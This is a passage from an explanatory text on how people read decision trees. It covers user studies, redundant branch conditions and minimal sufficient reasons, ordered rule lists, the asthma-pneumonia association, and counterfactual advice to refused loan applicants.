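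Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues report in the earlier paper *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that the students' answers also became less accurate, slower and less confident as the models grew. The students found logical questions, such as checking a statement against the model, considerably harder than classifying a case, but participants in the animal experiment did almost equally well on both. Those participants were trained in data mining, which may explain the difference. If so, the business students' results better indicate how an ordinary applicant would do.

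An experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson, also from 2011, measured opinion instead of performance. Students looked at pairs of models and said which was easier to understand. Later accounts put the number of students at either 50 or 100. They rated trees as more understandable than lists of rules, but this doesn't show that they would make fewer mistakes with trees.

The way a tree is displayed also matters. Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to compare trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible than the other. On average, participants rated a coloured diagram 2.31 points above a plain-text version of the same tree. They rated a tree with four leaves 1.92 points above one with ten, and a tree with meaningful names 1.54 points above one with meaningless names. For a lender, printing a tree as indented text could therefore reduce comprehensibility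 as much as making the tree more than twice as large.

All these trees were small. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) says it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees, but add that people rarely use large trees in practice.

If readers understand some trees better than others, a developer could choose between trees on that basis. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, tried this with trees that teach people to make medical classifications themselves. Such a tree needs enough rules to include the useful knowledge, but not so many that it overloads the learner. In the first experiments, people used trees to learn which cases of suspected cancer needed further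 tests. How well they understood a tree was related to its characteristics, so the researchers trained a second model to predict people's understanding from the tree. They then used its predictions to choose trees for new experiments on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. People understood the material significantly better and classified cases more accurately.

This method suits a clinic whose staff will use the same tree many times. A refused applicant, however, reads one branch once to find out about their own case. The best tree for learners might put the most useful medical knowledge first, while the best one for applicants would keep the branches that end in refusal short.

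### Noticing that the tree is wrong

A person who correctly traces a case through a tree arrives at the tree's answer even when that answer is wrong. To notice the mistake, they need some idea of the right answer.

In an experiment published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people could work out a model's predictions. Their models were linear, meaning they predicted by adding up weighted features, so the results may not carry over to trees. Friedler and colleagues, who describe an early version of the work, report that participants did this best when they could see the model's calculations. But seeing the calculations did not make them trust the model more or make them better at correcting its mistakes.

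A strange condition in a tree may be easier to spot than a strange weight in a long sum, because a branch shows only a few facts at a time. But the experiment shows that people can become better at predicting a model without becoming better at catching its errors, so being able to trace a branch doesn't prove that they can oversee the tree.

The closest test with trees comes from the animal experiment. In its hardest task, participants had to find an unusual property within a class, such as flightlessness in birds, by noticing that the tree had separated a few members of the class from the rest. They answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, with experts scoring 89% and students 64%. Since everyone knew the basic facts about animals, the experts' lead probably came from practice in reading whole trees.

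A doctor does something similar when reviewing a hospital's tree and finding "has asthma" on a branch that ends in "low risk". The doctor's task is harder in one respect, because the participants knew that there was something unusual to find and which class to look in. But a doctor knows far more about asthma than most people know about animals. A hospital would need someone who understands both the disease and the tree.

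### Why a convincing rule may not be correct

People may also accept a branch because it sounds right. On CrowdFlower, a website that paid people small sums for short tasks, 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada gave nearly 3,000 judgments about rules that programs had learned from data. In one experiment, they chose the more plausible rule in each of 158 pairs. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that applied to about the same number of cases. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings.

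Participants tended to prefer the longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and had no clear preference on the other two subjects. This counts against the idea that people want the shortest explanation, but it doesn't contradict the finding that short branches are quicker to trace. A person can find a rule easy to use and still think it leaves too much out. For example, "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but adding the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin gives a much better idea of the animal.

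Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. In Allahyari and Lavesson's experiment, students found larger models more understandable when the data concerned employment, which they probably knew something about, but preferred smaller models when the data concerned contact lenses. In an earlier project, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a display that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every recorded fact.

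One possible reason for liking longer rules is the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a description of a woman called Linda, which made her sound like a political activist. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was also a feminist, and 85% of participants chose the feminist bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

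$$P(\text{teller and feminist}) \le P(\text{teller}).$$

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles what they have in mind. The extra detail made the description more like Linda, though it could not make the description more probable. Similarly, a longer rule may look more like the reader's picture of a poisonous mushroom or an unreliable borrower.

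The comparison with Linda is limited because an extra condition in the IF part of a rule can raise the share of covered people who default, even though it can never increase the number of people covered. In the earlier loan file, 30 of the 50 borrowers with arrears defaulted, or 60%. If 20 of those 50 also had a low income, and 15 of the 20 defaulted, the longer rule would be right 75% of the time, and it would be sensible to prefer it. Participants in the CrowdFlower experiment usually had no such reason to prefer the longer rule, because the two rules in most pairs were about equally accurate.

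Some readers may misunderstand the word "and". In ordinary speech, "he invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, while a rule with "and" applies only when every condition holds. In a second experiment, participants first answered questions testing whether they understood this. They still preferred longer rules about mushrooms, but their preference for longer rules about cities was no longer statistically significant. Misreading "and" may therefore explain only part of the preference.

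A loan applicant could make the same misreading. Suppose the lender tells F that it refused the loan because of "a low income and a short time in the job". F has no arrears, so in the loan tree correcting either one would lead to approval. But if F takes them as two separate grounds, each enough for a refusal, F will think that correcting only one would be useless.

When participants could see both how often a rule was right and how many cases it covered, they preferred rules that were right more often but took almost no account of the number of cases. This matters for trees that print the training records at each leaf. A leaf where all six borrowers defaulted looks more convincing than one where 90 out of 100 did, but C4.5's pessimistic estimate of the error rate is about 21% for the first leaf and about 13% for the second.

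Another experiment in the series suggests that a single condition can make a whole rule persuasive. On three of the four subjects, participants tended to prefer the rule that contained the condition they thought most relevant, even if its other conditions seemed less relevant. People also trust rules more when the conditions are related to each other. They readily accept that a city has a high quality of life if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers, but are more doubtful if the second condition is instead that many airlines started there.

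Such preferences are weak evidence of whether a rule is correct. In data on the French departments, a rule using latitude and longitude separates the mainland from the overseas departments, but so does a less natural-looking rule that combines a geographic fact with a demographic one. The CrowdFlower participants could not check most of the rules they judged, because the researchers had deliberately chosen topics that people could follow but not assess reliably. A refused loan applicant is in much the same position, because they know their own income and debts but have not seen the lender's records.

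A lender could take advantage of this without lying. Applicant H has a low income, is in arrears and has been in their job for a short time. H is refused on branch 4 of the tree, which does not test for arrears. If the lender's letter also mentioned the arrears, the refusal would probably seem better justified, although the arrears had no part in it.

### Who took part in the experiments

The people in these experiments were mostly students, computing specialists and online workers. Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, point out that researchers often turn to students because a model's intended users are hard to recruit. They add that students can suit some experiments, since their similar training makes it easier to isolate the effect of the model. But they advise researchers to match participants as closely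 as possible to the people who will do the real task.

The people who need to follow a tree used for credit or benefits decisions include the applicants, who may do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. A refused applicant has probably never seen a decision tree and may be reading the letter under stress. But applicants also know their own circumstances well and have a stronger reason to read carefully than a participant paid seven cents for a judgment about mushrooms. The choice of participants can change the results substantially. In the animal experiment, the gap between experts and students was 25 percentage points on the hardest task.

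A lender can test its own refusal letters without waiting for researchers to settle this. It could watch five refused applicants read their letters, ask each what the decision depended on, and rewrite whatever confused them. Bibal and colleagues cite a finding from research on software design that five users are enough to reveal about 85% of usability problems. The lender would need many more people to estimate how many of its applicants understand the letter. If 30% of applicants would misread it, there is still about a one in six chance ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$) that all five would read it correctly.

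## Which conditions on a branch produced the outcome

A person can trace a branch correctly and still misjudge which of its conditions mattered. Applicant D has an adequate income, arrears and a job of under two years, and the lender refuses D on branch 3. Read as a rule, that branch makes all three conditions for the refusal, including the adequate income. But D's income made no difference, because the lender also refuses applicant H, who differs from D only in having a low income. Arrears and a job of under two years are enough for a refusal, and income appears on the branch only because the tree tests it first.

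A readable branch can justify a decision only if it states the conditions that produced the outcome. Whether it does is partly a question of logic, and computer scientists have worked out how to answer that part for any tree.

### Sufficient reasons and contrasts

A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the outcome whatever the other facts are, but would not if any fact were removed from the set. D's arrears and short job form such a set. A contrastive explanation, or contrast, is a set of facts whose change could have produced a different outcome, with no unnecessary facts in the set. D's arrears are one contrast and the short job is another, because changing either one leads to approval. A condition on a branch is redundant if the remaining conditions still guarantee the outcome.

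Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, write these definitions in logical notation. Let $v$ be the actual case, $x$ any possible case, and $\kappa(x)$ the outcome that the tree gives to $x$. The actual outcome is $c = \kappa(v)$. A set of facts $X$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

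In words, every possible case that agrees with the actual one on the facts in $X$ has the same outcome. A set $Y$ can change the outcome if

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c,$$

which means that at least one case with a different outcome agrees with the actual one on everything outside $Y$. If no smaller set inside $X$ is sufficient, $X$ is a minimal sufficient reason, which much of the literature calls an "abductive explanation". In the same way, $Y$ is a contrast if no smaller set inside it can change the outcome.

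To check that a sufficient set is minimal, one only has to try removing each fact by itself. Adding facts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so if the set no longer guarantees the outcome after one fact is removed, removing more facts cannot restore the guarantee.

A reason is minimal if the outcome is no longer guaranteed once any of its facts is removed, so a minimal reason may not be the shortest one. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an example in which the same case has two minimal reasons, one with two facts and one with three, and the longer does not contain the shorter.

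The definition needs adjusting for numerical features. If a tree refuses applicants with incomes below £20,000, "your income is £17,350" states the reason poorly, because it covers only people with exactly that income. Izza and colleagues therefore also define reasons for a branch, in which the branch's condition ("income below £20,000") replaces the exact value. Such a reason applies to everyone on the branch, but it can include only features that the branch tests.

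### Redundant conditions in the loan tree

Four of the six branches in the loan tree have a redundant condition.

| Branch | Conditions | Outcome | Redundant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adequate income, no arrears | Approve | None |
| 2 | Adequate income, arrears, two years or more in job | Approve | Arrears |
| 3 | Adequate income, arrears, under two years in job | Refuse | Adequate income |
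| 4 | Low income, under two years in job | Refuse | None |
| 5 | Low income, two years or more in job, no arrears | Approve | Low income |
| 6 | Low income, two years or more in job, arrears | Refuse | Two years or more in job |

This tree approves exactly the applicants who have at least two of the three favourable facts. On a branch with three conditions, two are enough to determine the outcome, and the redundant third favours the opposite outcome. This is why arrears appear among the conditions for an approval, and a long time in the job appears among those for a refusal.

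Trees about more serious decisions also contain redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues examine a small published tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One of its branches predicts reoffending for people aged 25 or under with two or three earlier offences and no juvenile crimes. The last condition is redundant because the tree makes the same prediction for people of that age who do have juvenile crimes. A defendant who read the branch as a list of reasons would think their clean juvenile record was one reason the tree predicted they would reoffend.

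Removing whole conditions does not always make a rule as general as it could be. On that branch, "two or three earlier offences" could become "two or more", since the tree also predicts reoffending for everyone with more than three. Izza and colleagues point this out but leave widening the ranges to later work.

### Testing whether a condition is needed

Redundant conditions can be found by listing every possible case, as the earlier table does for the eight kinds of loan applicant. This soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes/no facts allow more than a million combinations. A faster method is to check only the branches with a different outcome. Each case follows exactly one branch, so its outcome can change only if it could move to one of those.

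For branch 3, which ends in refusal, the test works as follows:

1. Let income take any value and keep the arrears and the short job fixed. Branch 1 leads to approval but requires no arrears. Branch 2 requires two years in the job, and branch 5 requires both. The applicant cannot reach any of them, so income is redundant.
2. Leave income free and let arrears vary too. An applicant with an adequate income and no arrears would follow branch 1 and get the loan, so the arrears condition has to stay.
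3. Fix the arrears again and let the time in the job vary. An applicant with an adequate income and two years in the job would follow branch 2 and get the loan, so the job condition has to stay as well.

Only two conditions remain after the test, arrears and a short job. The program goes through the tree at most once for each condition, so the number of steps grows no faster than the number of nodes multiplied by the number of features. A tree with 507 nodes and nine features needs at most about 4,600 steps per branch. Finding the reason with the fewest facts is much harder, and no known method does it quickly in every case.

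Unlike C4.5's shortening of rules, dropping a redundant condition never changes anybody's outcome.

### How reasons and contrasts determine each other

Comparing branches is another way to run the same test. Branch 3 differs from branch 1 on arrears, from branch 2 on the job, and from branch 5 on all three facts. A set of facts guarantees refusal only if it includes at least one difference from every approving branch, since otherwise the applicant could still end up on an approving branch. The smallest such set is arrears and the job.

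A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if removing any member would leave a set that no longer does so. Izza and colleagues use a general result that the minimal sufficient reasons for a case are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrasts, and the contrasts are exactly the minimal hitting sets of those reasons.

A sufficient reason must share at least one fact with every contrast. Otherwise, one could change the outcome by changing the facts in some contrast while keeping every fact in the reason, so the reason would not guarantee the outcome. Conversely, any set that includes a fact from every contrast is sufficient, because the facts outside it do not contain a complete contrast and changing them cannot alter the outcome.

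Applicant H has a low income, arrears and a short time in the job, all of which are unfavourable. Any two of these facts guarantee refusal, so H has three minimal sufficient reasons. Correcting one fact is not enough for approval, but correcting any two is, so H also has three contrasts. Any two of these pairs share a fact, as the result requires.

H's case also shows that a branch can leave out a fact that could prevent approval. H and F are both on branch 4, which doesn't include a check for arrears. Changing either the income or the job would lead to approval for F, who has no arrears, but not for H, because the tree would then check H's arrears.

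The result implies that a fact belongs to at least one minimal reason exactly when it belongs to at least one contrast. This gives a strict test of whether a fact is irrelevant to a case. D's adequate income is in none of D's reasons or contrasts, while H's arrears are in two of each.

Contrasts are also easier to list than minimal reasons. A case can have no more contrasts than the tree has branches with a different outcome, and a program can find them all quickly. There can be far more minimal reasons. If a case had ten contrasts, each a separate pair of facts, a minimal reason would take one fact from each pair, so there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal reasons.

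### Why the smallest tree can still have redundant conditions

Izza and colleagues prove that for some policies, every possible tree has redundant conditions, so a better program couldn't remove them. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree for this policy has to start by checking one of the signs. If the applicant has it, the tree refuses. If not, the tree has to check another, because any of the remaining nine could still lead to a refusal. The branch for an applicant refused on a later sign therefore includes the earlier checks, even though that one sign was enough for a refusal.

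The last branch that ends in refusal therefore has ten conditions, namely that the applicant lacks nine of the signs and has the tenth. Only the tenth is needed. Across the ten branches that end in refusal there are

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$$

conditions, of which 45 are redundant. Changing the order of the questions changes which sign comes last but not these totals. The tree has no wasted questions either, since it needs all ten to identify the applicants who have no warning signs.

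Reordering the loan tree's questions does not remove the problem. The three facts count equally, so whichever comes first, the tree needs six branches, and four of them have a redundant condition.

Branches can contain redundant conditions because they cannot overlap, while the shortest rules for an outcome often do. In the loan tree, the shortest rules for approval are adequate income with no arrears, adequate income with a long time in the job, and no arrears with a long time in the job. Applicant A satisfies all three but can follow only one branch. Branch 2 includes the redundant arrears condition because it separates that branch from branch 1. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has no redundant conditions only if its outcomes can be described by shortest rules that never overlap, and they argue that this is rare in practice.

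### How common redundancy is

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees they trained on 67 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial tool designed to produce small, readable trees, and they limited it to six questions per branch. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is an older program, which they ran with pruning but without that limit. On average, 32.1% of the branches in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant condition.

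The averages conceal large differences between datasets, as these figures from the 2020 paper show.

| Dataset | Branches (IAI) | Redundant (IAI) | Branches (ITI) | Redundant (ITI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 23 | 73% | 254 | 69% |
| Reoffending | 53 | 28% | 306 | 53% |
| Personal income | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |

In both trees for the loan data, the redundant branches covered 80% of all possible combinations of facts. The share of applicants they covered may be different, because some combinations are common and others may never occur. About a quarter of the features on a redundant branch were unnecessary, which is one or two on a branch with six questions.

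Branches in deep trees can be much more redundant. In an ITI tree for a thyroid dataset, one branch had a length of 40, but its minimal reasons contained only five or six features. Part of that difference may arise because a deep branch can test the same feature several times, while it appears only once in a reason. In a 2023 summary of their work, the same researchers describe a published tree for diagnosing heart disease in which at least ten of the 19 conditions on one branch were redundant.

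Even programs that search for the best small tree can produce branches with redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues analysed a tree that Optimal Sparse Decision Trees had produced for the game of tic-tac-toe. Each question is whether player X holds a particular square. One branch has five conditions: X holds the top-right and bottom-right corners but not the centre or the other two corners. The two corners that X holds are enough to guarantee the tree's prediction, so the other three conditions are redundant. A sufficient reason like this guarantees only the tree's output, not the result of the game, and this tree was right about only 83% of test cases.

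The best evidence that better training helps comes from newer experiments by Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. They compared IAI with scikit-learn, which builds its trees greedily. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that they could analyse within an hour had conditions that were redundant because other branches led to the same outcome, and on average 33% of a tree's conditions were redundant. Of the 177 IAI trees, 135 had such conditions, and the average among those was 10%. The loan tree, with four redundant conditions out of 16, falls between these averages. The IAI trees were also about half the size, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from having fewer branches.

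### Rule sets and ordered lists

If the trouble comes from forcing rules not to overlap, a lender could replace the tree with a set of separate rules, each as short as possible. But overlapping rules conflict when they lead to different outcomes. Suppose one rule approves anyone with an adequate income and another refuses anyone with arrears and a short time in the job. Both apply to D, so neither guarantees its outcome unless the lender also has a principle for choosing between them.

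Conflicts like this are common in learned rule sets. Siala and colleagues checked pairs of rules with different outcomes to see whether a single case could satisfy both. About half of the pairs overlapped in sets learned with Orange, a data-analysis program, and 99% did in sets learned with Boomer, a program that combines rules by boosting. This is partly because short rules that test different facts can nearly always apply together. In Boomer the overlap is also intentional, because the program adds up the contributions of many rules. As in a tree ensemble, the outcome then can't be explained by citing one rule, because no single rule decides the case.

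Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that a set of rules may also leave some cases unmatched unless it includes a default outcome. They add that an earlier method for limiting conflicts counted only conflicts among the training records, so new cases could still match two conflicting rules.

Putting the rules in order, as C4.5 does, removes the conflicts. This ordered list gives the same outcome as the loan tree for all eight kinds of applicant:

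1. IF there are arrears AND the job has lasted under two years, THEN refuse.
2. OTHERWISE, IF income is adequate, THEN approve.
3. OTHERWISE, IF there are arrears, THEN refuse.
4. OTHERWISE, IF the job has lasted under two years, THEN refuse.
5. OTHERWISE, approve.

Applicant B has an adequate income, no arrears and a short time in the job, and gets the loan under rule 2. That rule mentions only income, but D's refusal shows that an adequate income does not guarantee approval. B's sufficient reason also includes having no arrears, which kept B from matching rule 1. A rule taken from an ordered list may therefore omit conditions needed for the outcome, whereas a branch of a tree may include unnecessary ones.

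The missing conditions can be difficult to recover. A program can always find a minimal reason quickly for a tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that finding one for an ordered list is computationally hard in general, although existing software usually does it efficiently.

Siala and colleagues identify two requirements for reading a minimal reason straight from a rule. Rules with different outcomes must not overlap, and no rule may have a redundant condition. The branches of a decision tree never overlap, so the conditions on a branch are always sufficient for its outcome, but some of them may be redundant.

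### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means having short explanations. That condition matters because a redundant test on a short branch hardly affects whether a tree is simulatable in Lipton's sense, and D can still trace branch 3 in seconds. The problem arises when D treats every test on the branch as a reason for the refusal.

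Izza and colleagues' own experiments also suggest a reply to their criticism, because redundant conditions take very little time to remove. Training an IAI tree took 70 seconds on average, and finding the redundant conditions on all its branches took 0.06 seconds. For ITI, the figures were 0.1 and 0.29 seconds. Izza and colleagues accept this, and argue that trees deserve their reputation because a computer can explain them quickly and exactly, not because their branches are already good explanations.

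This answers the objection better for a lender than for an applicant, because the test compares a branch with all the branches that have a different outcome and so needs the whole tree. One of the attractions of a tree was that a branch could be read on its own. If D receives only branch 3, D can see that its three conditions together lead to refusal, but not that the income condition is redundant or which of the conditions D would have to dispute.

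The lender therefore has to run the test and send D the result. D would then be relying on a second program, which resembles the arrangement Rudin objects to, but the shortened reason is not an approximation of the tree. Anyone with a copy of the tree can confirm the reason, by hand if there are six branches. With 254 branches, they would need software or a lot of time.

A branch accurately records the conditions that the tree checked on the way to the outcome, and together those conditions guarantee it. But the branch does not show that the outcome depended on every condition, and for many branches it did not.

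### Whether the shortest reason is the one a person needs

A shorter reason can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the full branch. The 2023 summary describes a tree for diagnosing the most severe form of meningitis without invasive tests. One branch that ends in a diagnosis of severe disease tests the patient's age, the patient's zone, and three symptoms. The symptoms are redundant, because the tree gives that diagnosis to every patient over five in a particular zone, with or without them. A doctor reading the full branch might assume that the symptoms affected the diagnosis, but the problem is obvious when only age and zone are listed.

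Removing a condition loses information that is useful for other purposes. Given the arrears and the short job, D's adequate income has no effect on the refusal. But if the lender discovers that the arrears belong to somebody else, D gets the loan, whereas with a low income D would be in F's position and still be refused. D therefore has good reason to make sure that the lender has recorded the income correctly, even though it is not a reason for the refusal.

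An auditor may also need the full branch. Suppose a lender's decision tree tests nationality, but the test is redundant on one applicant's branch. The minimal reason would omit nationality because it made no difference to that applicant's outcome. An auditor checking whether the lender uses nationality at all would want to know about the test.

Whether a condition is redundant also depends on which cases the test considers. The definition covers every combination of facts, including impossible ones, such as Siala and colleagues' example of an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000. If the test excludes such combinations, a condition that seemed necessary may become redundant, because it mattered only in cases that could never occur. Two people could therefore analyse the same tree correctly and reach different minimal reasons.

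The most awkward problem is that several minimal reasons can hold at once. In a tree for one of the larger datasets, Izza and colleagues found 39 minimal reasons for a single branch, each with two to four features. The program described above returns only one, which depends on the order in which it tests the conditions and not on what the person most needs to know.

A lender could take advantage of this. It could tell H that it refused the loan because of any two of three facts: a low income, a short time in the job, and arrears. Each pair gives a true reason with no redundant condition. If the lender doubted its record of the arrears, it could cite the other two facts, and H would have no cause to check that record. Giving H all three reasons would prevent this and take only a few lines. With 39 reasons, somebody has to choose which to give, and the logic of the tree provides no basis for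 the choice.

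## How a branch is misread as importance, cause, advice or certainty

Once a lender has removed the redundant conditions from a branch, those that remain are enough to guarantee the outcome, but an applicant can still draw conclusions from them that the branch does not support by itself. The applicant may think that the first condition is the most important, or that the conditions cause default. A refused applicant may also treat the conditions as a list of things to put right, or assume that the lender was sure of its prediction.

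### Why the first question may not be the most important

The three facts in the loan tree count equally, even though testing income first makes it look the most important. Changing any one fact alone would reverse the outcome in four of the eight cases. These are applicants B, C, F and G for income, B, D, E and G for arrears, and C, D, E and F for time in the job.

If the training records had followed the same pattern, with all eight combinations equally common, a split on any of the three facts would have lowered the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.375, and the program would have had to choose among them arbitrarily. Exact ties are rare in real records, but a single borrower can decide a near-tie. In the earlier file of 100 borrowers, 30 of the 50 with arrears defaulted, and the split on arrears gained 0.08. If 50 borrowers had low incomes and 31 of them defaulted, a split on income would gain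 0.097. The program would then put income at the root, although the two facts predict default almost equally well.

A model can even leave out a fact that most people would call important. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that used between six and 46 facts about each patient to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would survive. When the models picked out similar shares of patients as likely survivors, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The model with six facts was the only one that left out the patient's age. As a result, it could not single out a group of especially safe patients smaller than about a third of the total, so how much age mattered depended on what the doctors wanted the model to do.

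Reading the first question as the most important has some merit. The lender asks it of everybody, and a greedy program chooses the question that best separates the outcomes by itself, so its answer would be a sensible fact to keep if the lender could record only one. But that choice reflects the whole file of borrowers, not any one applicant. D's branch starts with income, yet income played no part in D's refusal. In a hand-written flowchart, the first question may simply be the easiest to check.

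### Association and cause in the asthma rule

The pneumonia study was part of a project to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The records covered 14,199 people admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a method that learned IF-THEN rules from one of the project's datasets learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The method was not a decision tree, but a branch from "has asthma" to "low risk" would record the same association.

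Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment mentioned earlier explains the pattern. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The pattern did not depend on the type of model. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, analysed the same hospital database with an additive model. After they adjusted for the other recorded facts, a history of asthma was still associated with 20% lower odds of death.

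As a description of patients who received the usual care, then, the rule was correct. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% die at home. The hospital's records give

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 0.05,$$

but a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs

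$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}) = 0.20.$$

No program can learn the second figure from these records alone, because they include nobody who stayed at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described the project's rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They acknowledged that any model built from the database had to assume that low-risk patients would do no worse outside hospital, and they planned to test that assumption using a separate study that followed patients both in hospital and at home.

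Lenders can make the same mistake. If loan officers have always demanded a guarantor from applicants with arrears, those borrowers may have defaulted less often than others. A tree trained on their records could then predict a lower risk of default for applicants with arrears. If the lender stopped asking them for guarantors because of that prediction, it would remove the safeguard that had kept their defaults low.

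Prediction doesn't always require knowing causes. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will die next year under the same care could use the asthma rule as it stands. A lender that keeps its terms and checks unchanged may also be able to rely on associations. Those associations become unreliable when the decision changes the treatment that produced them.

A stronger defence of readable models is that people caught the asthma rule because they could read it. Caruana and colleagues write that the project's neural networks were its most accurate models and had surely learned the same pattern. The team could have repaired that fault but could not know what else the networks had learned, so it chose logistic regression. That model also treated asthma as protective, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

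The defence has limits, though. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers noticed similar problems with those conditions only when they looked at a modern additive model. Lengerich and colleagues found that a history of chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, a larger difference than for asthma. Doctors who read the original rules found the misleading asthma pattern but could not have found the larger one for chest pain.

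Finding a bad condition also doesn't settle how to repair it. If the hospital deletes asthma from the model, patients with asthma will appear to be at about average risk, even though their risk is much higher without hospital care. An expert can adjust the contribution of asthma by hand in an additive model, but in a tree each answer to the asthma question may lead to different further questions, so somebody has to decide which to keep.

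### What a refused applicant should change

Advice based on a branch can go wrong for the same reason. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome, such as "with two years in your job, you would have got the loan". Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) point out in *From What Ifs to Insights* that such statements are based on correlations in the training data and may recommend changes that have no effect in the real world. Once F has been in the job for two years, the lender will approve the loan, even though F may be no more likely to repay it.

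Following the advice may not get H approved. The lender's letter lists the conditions on branch 4, "low income, short time in job". But H also has arrears, which the letter leaves out, so H will still be refused after correcting only one of the two listed conditions.

H needs to change two of the three facts. Clearing the arrears and moving to a better-paid job would be enough, because branch 1 doesn't test how long H has been in the job. Clearing the arrears and staying in the job for two years would also work. The pair that the letter suggests may be the hardest, because moving to a better-paid job resets the time in the job to zero.

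*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind advice of this kind. One is that a change in a recorded feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, which shortens job tenure, or waiting for a raise, which lengthens it. The two actions move the applicant to different places in the tree.

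Recommending the smallest change also assumes that the lender can compare different changes using only its training data. The program needs an exchange rate between features. A year in the job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for the applicant. Counting changes, as one might for the loan tree, avoids the exchange rate but treats every change as equally hard. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that whether a counterfactual is true can even depend on the standard of similarity used.

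Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that the loan is the only thing at stake. An applicant who is about to move to a job with better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current job for the sake of a credit application. The lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about the applicant's health, family and plans, but that would be a serious intrusion.

The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Stability matters because a lender may retrain its model while an applicant is still following the advice. In a monotonic model, an improvement never counts against the applicant, so partial progress cannot make things worse. If the lender also sets an interest rate, there are more than two outcomes, and an applicant who follows the advice may get only an expensive loan.

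The loan tree is monotonic, but many learned trees are not. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, trained trees on two credit datasets and generated counterfactuals from them. One applicant was refused a loan of £836 but would have been granted £663 or less, or any amount between £883 and £1,285. Another would have been accepted with more than £100 in savings, or with no savings account. In the second dataset, from the FICO challenge, a person with 20 satisfactory credit accounts would have had a better prediction with ten or fewer. These statements were true of the trees but are absurd as advice, though they show a developer that something is wrong with the model.

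*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports an experiment on how people use such advice. Online participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students who had been turned down for internships. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in four skills. The rejection letter either gave exact improvements that would lead to acceptance or ranked the three most important skills. Participants then chose courses for the student, aiming for acceptance in as few semesters as possible. The model that made the decisions did not take the course timetable into account.

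In the main experiment, with 100 participants in the analysis, acceptance rates were about the same for the two kinds of letter, at 78.5% with exact improvements and 77.2% with ranked skills. But when the recommended courses took three semesters and a two-semester route existed, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with exact improvements and 2.47 with ranked skills. Even so, 74% of participants preferred the exact improvements. In a later experiment, a letter with two alternative sets of improvements raised the acceptance rate, but participants still took longer than with ranked skills when the timetable delayed the recommended courses.

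Some participants also took a larger recommended improvement to mean that the skill was more important. In this model it could mean that the skill was less important, because the four skills had weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A student needed four extra stars in the least important skill to gain as much as from one extra star in the most important.

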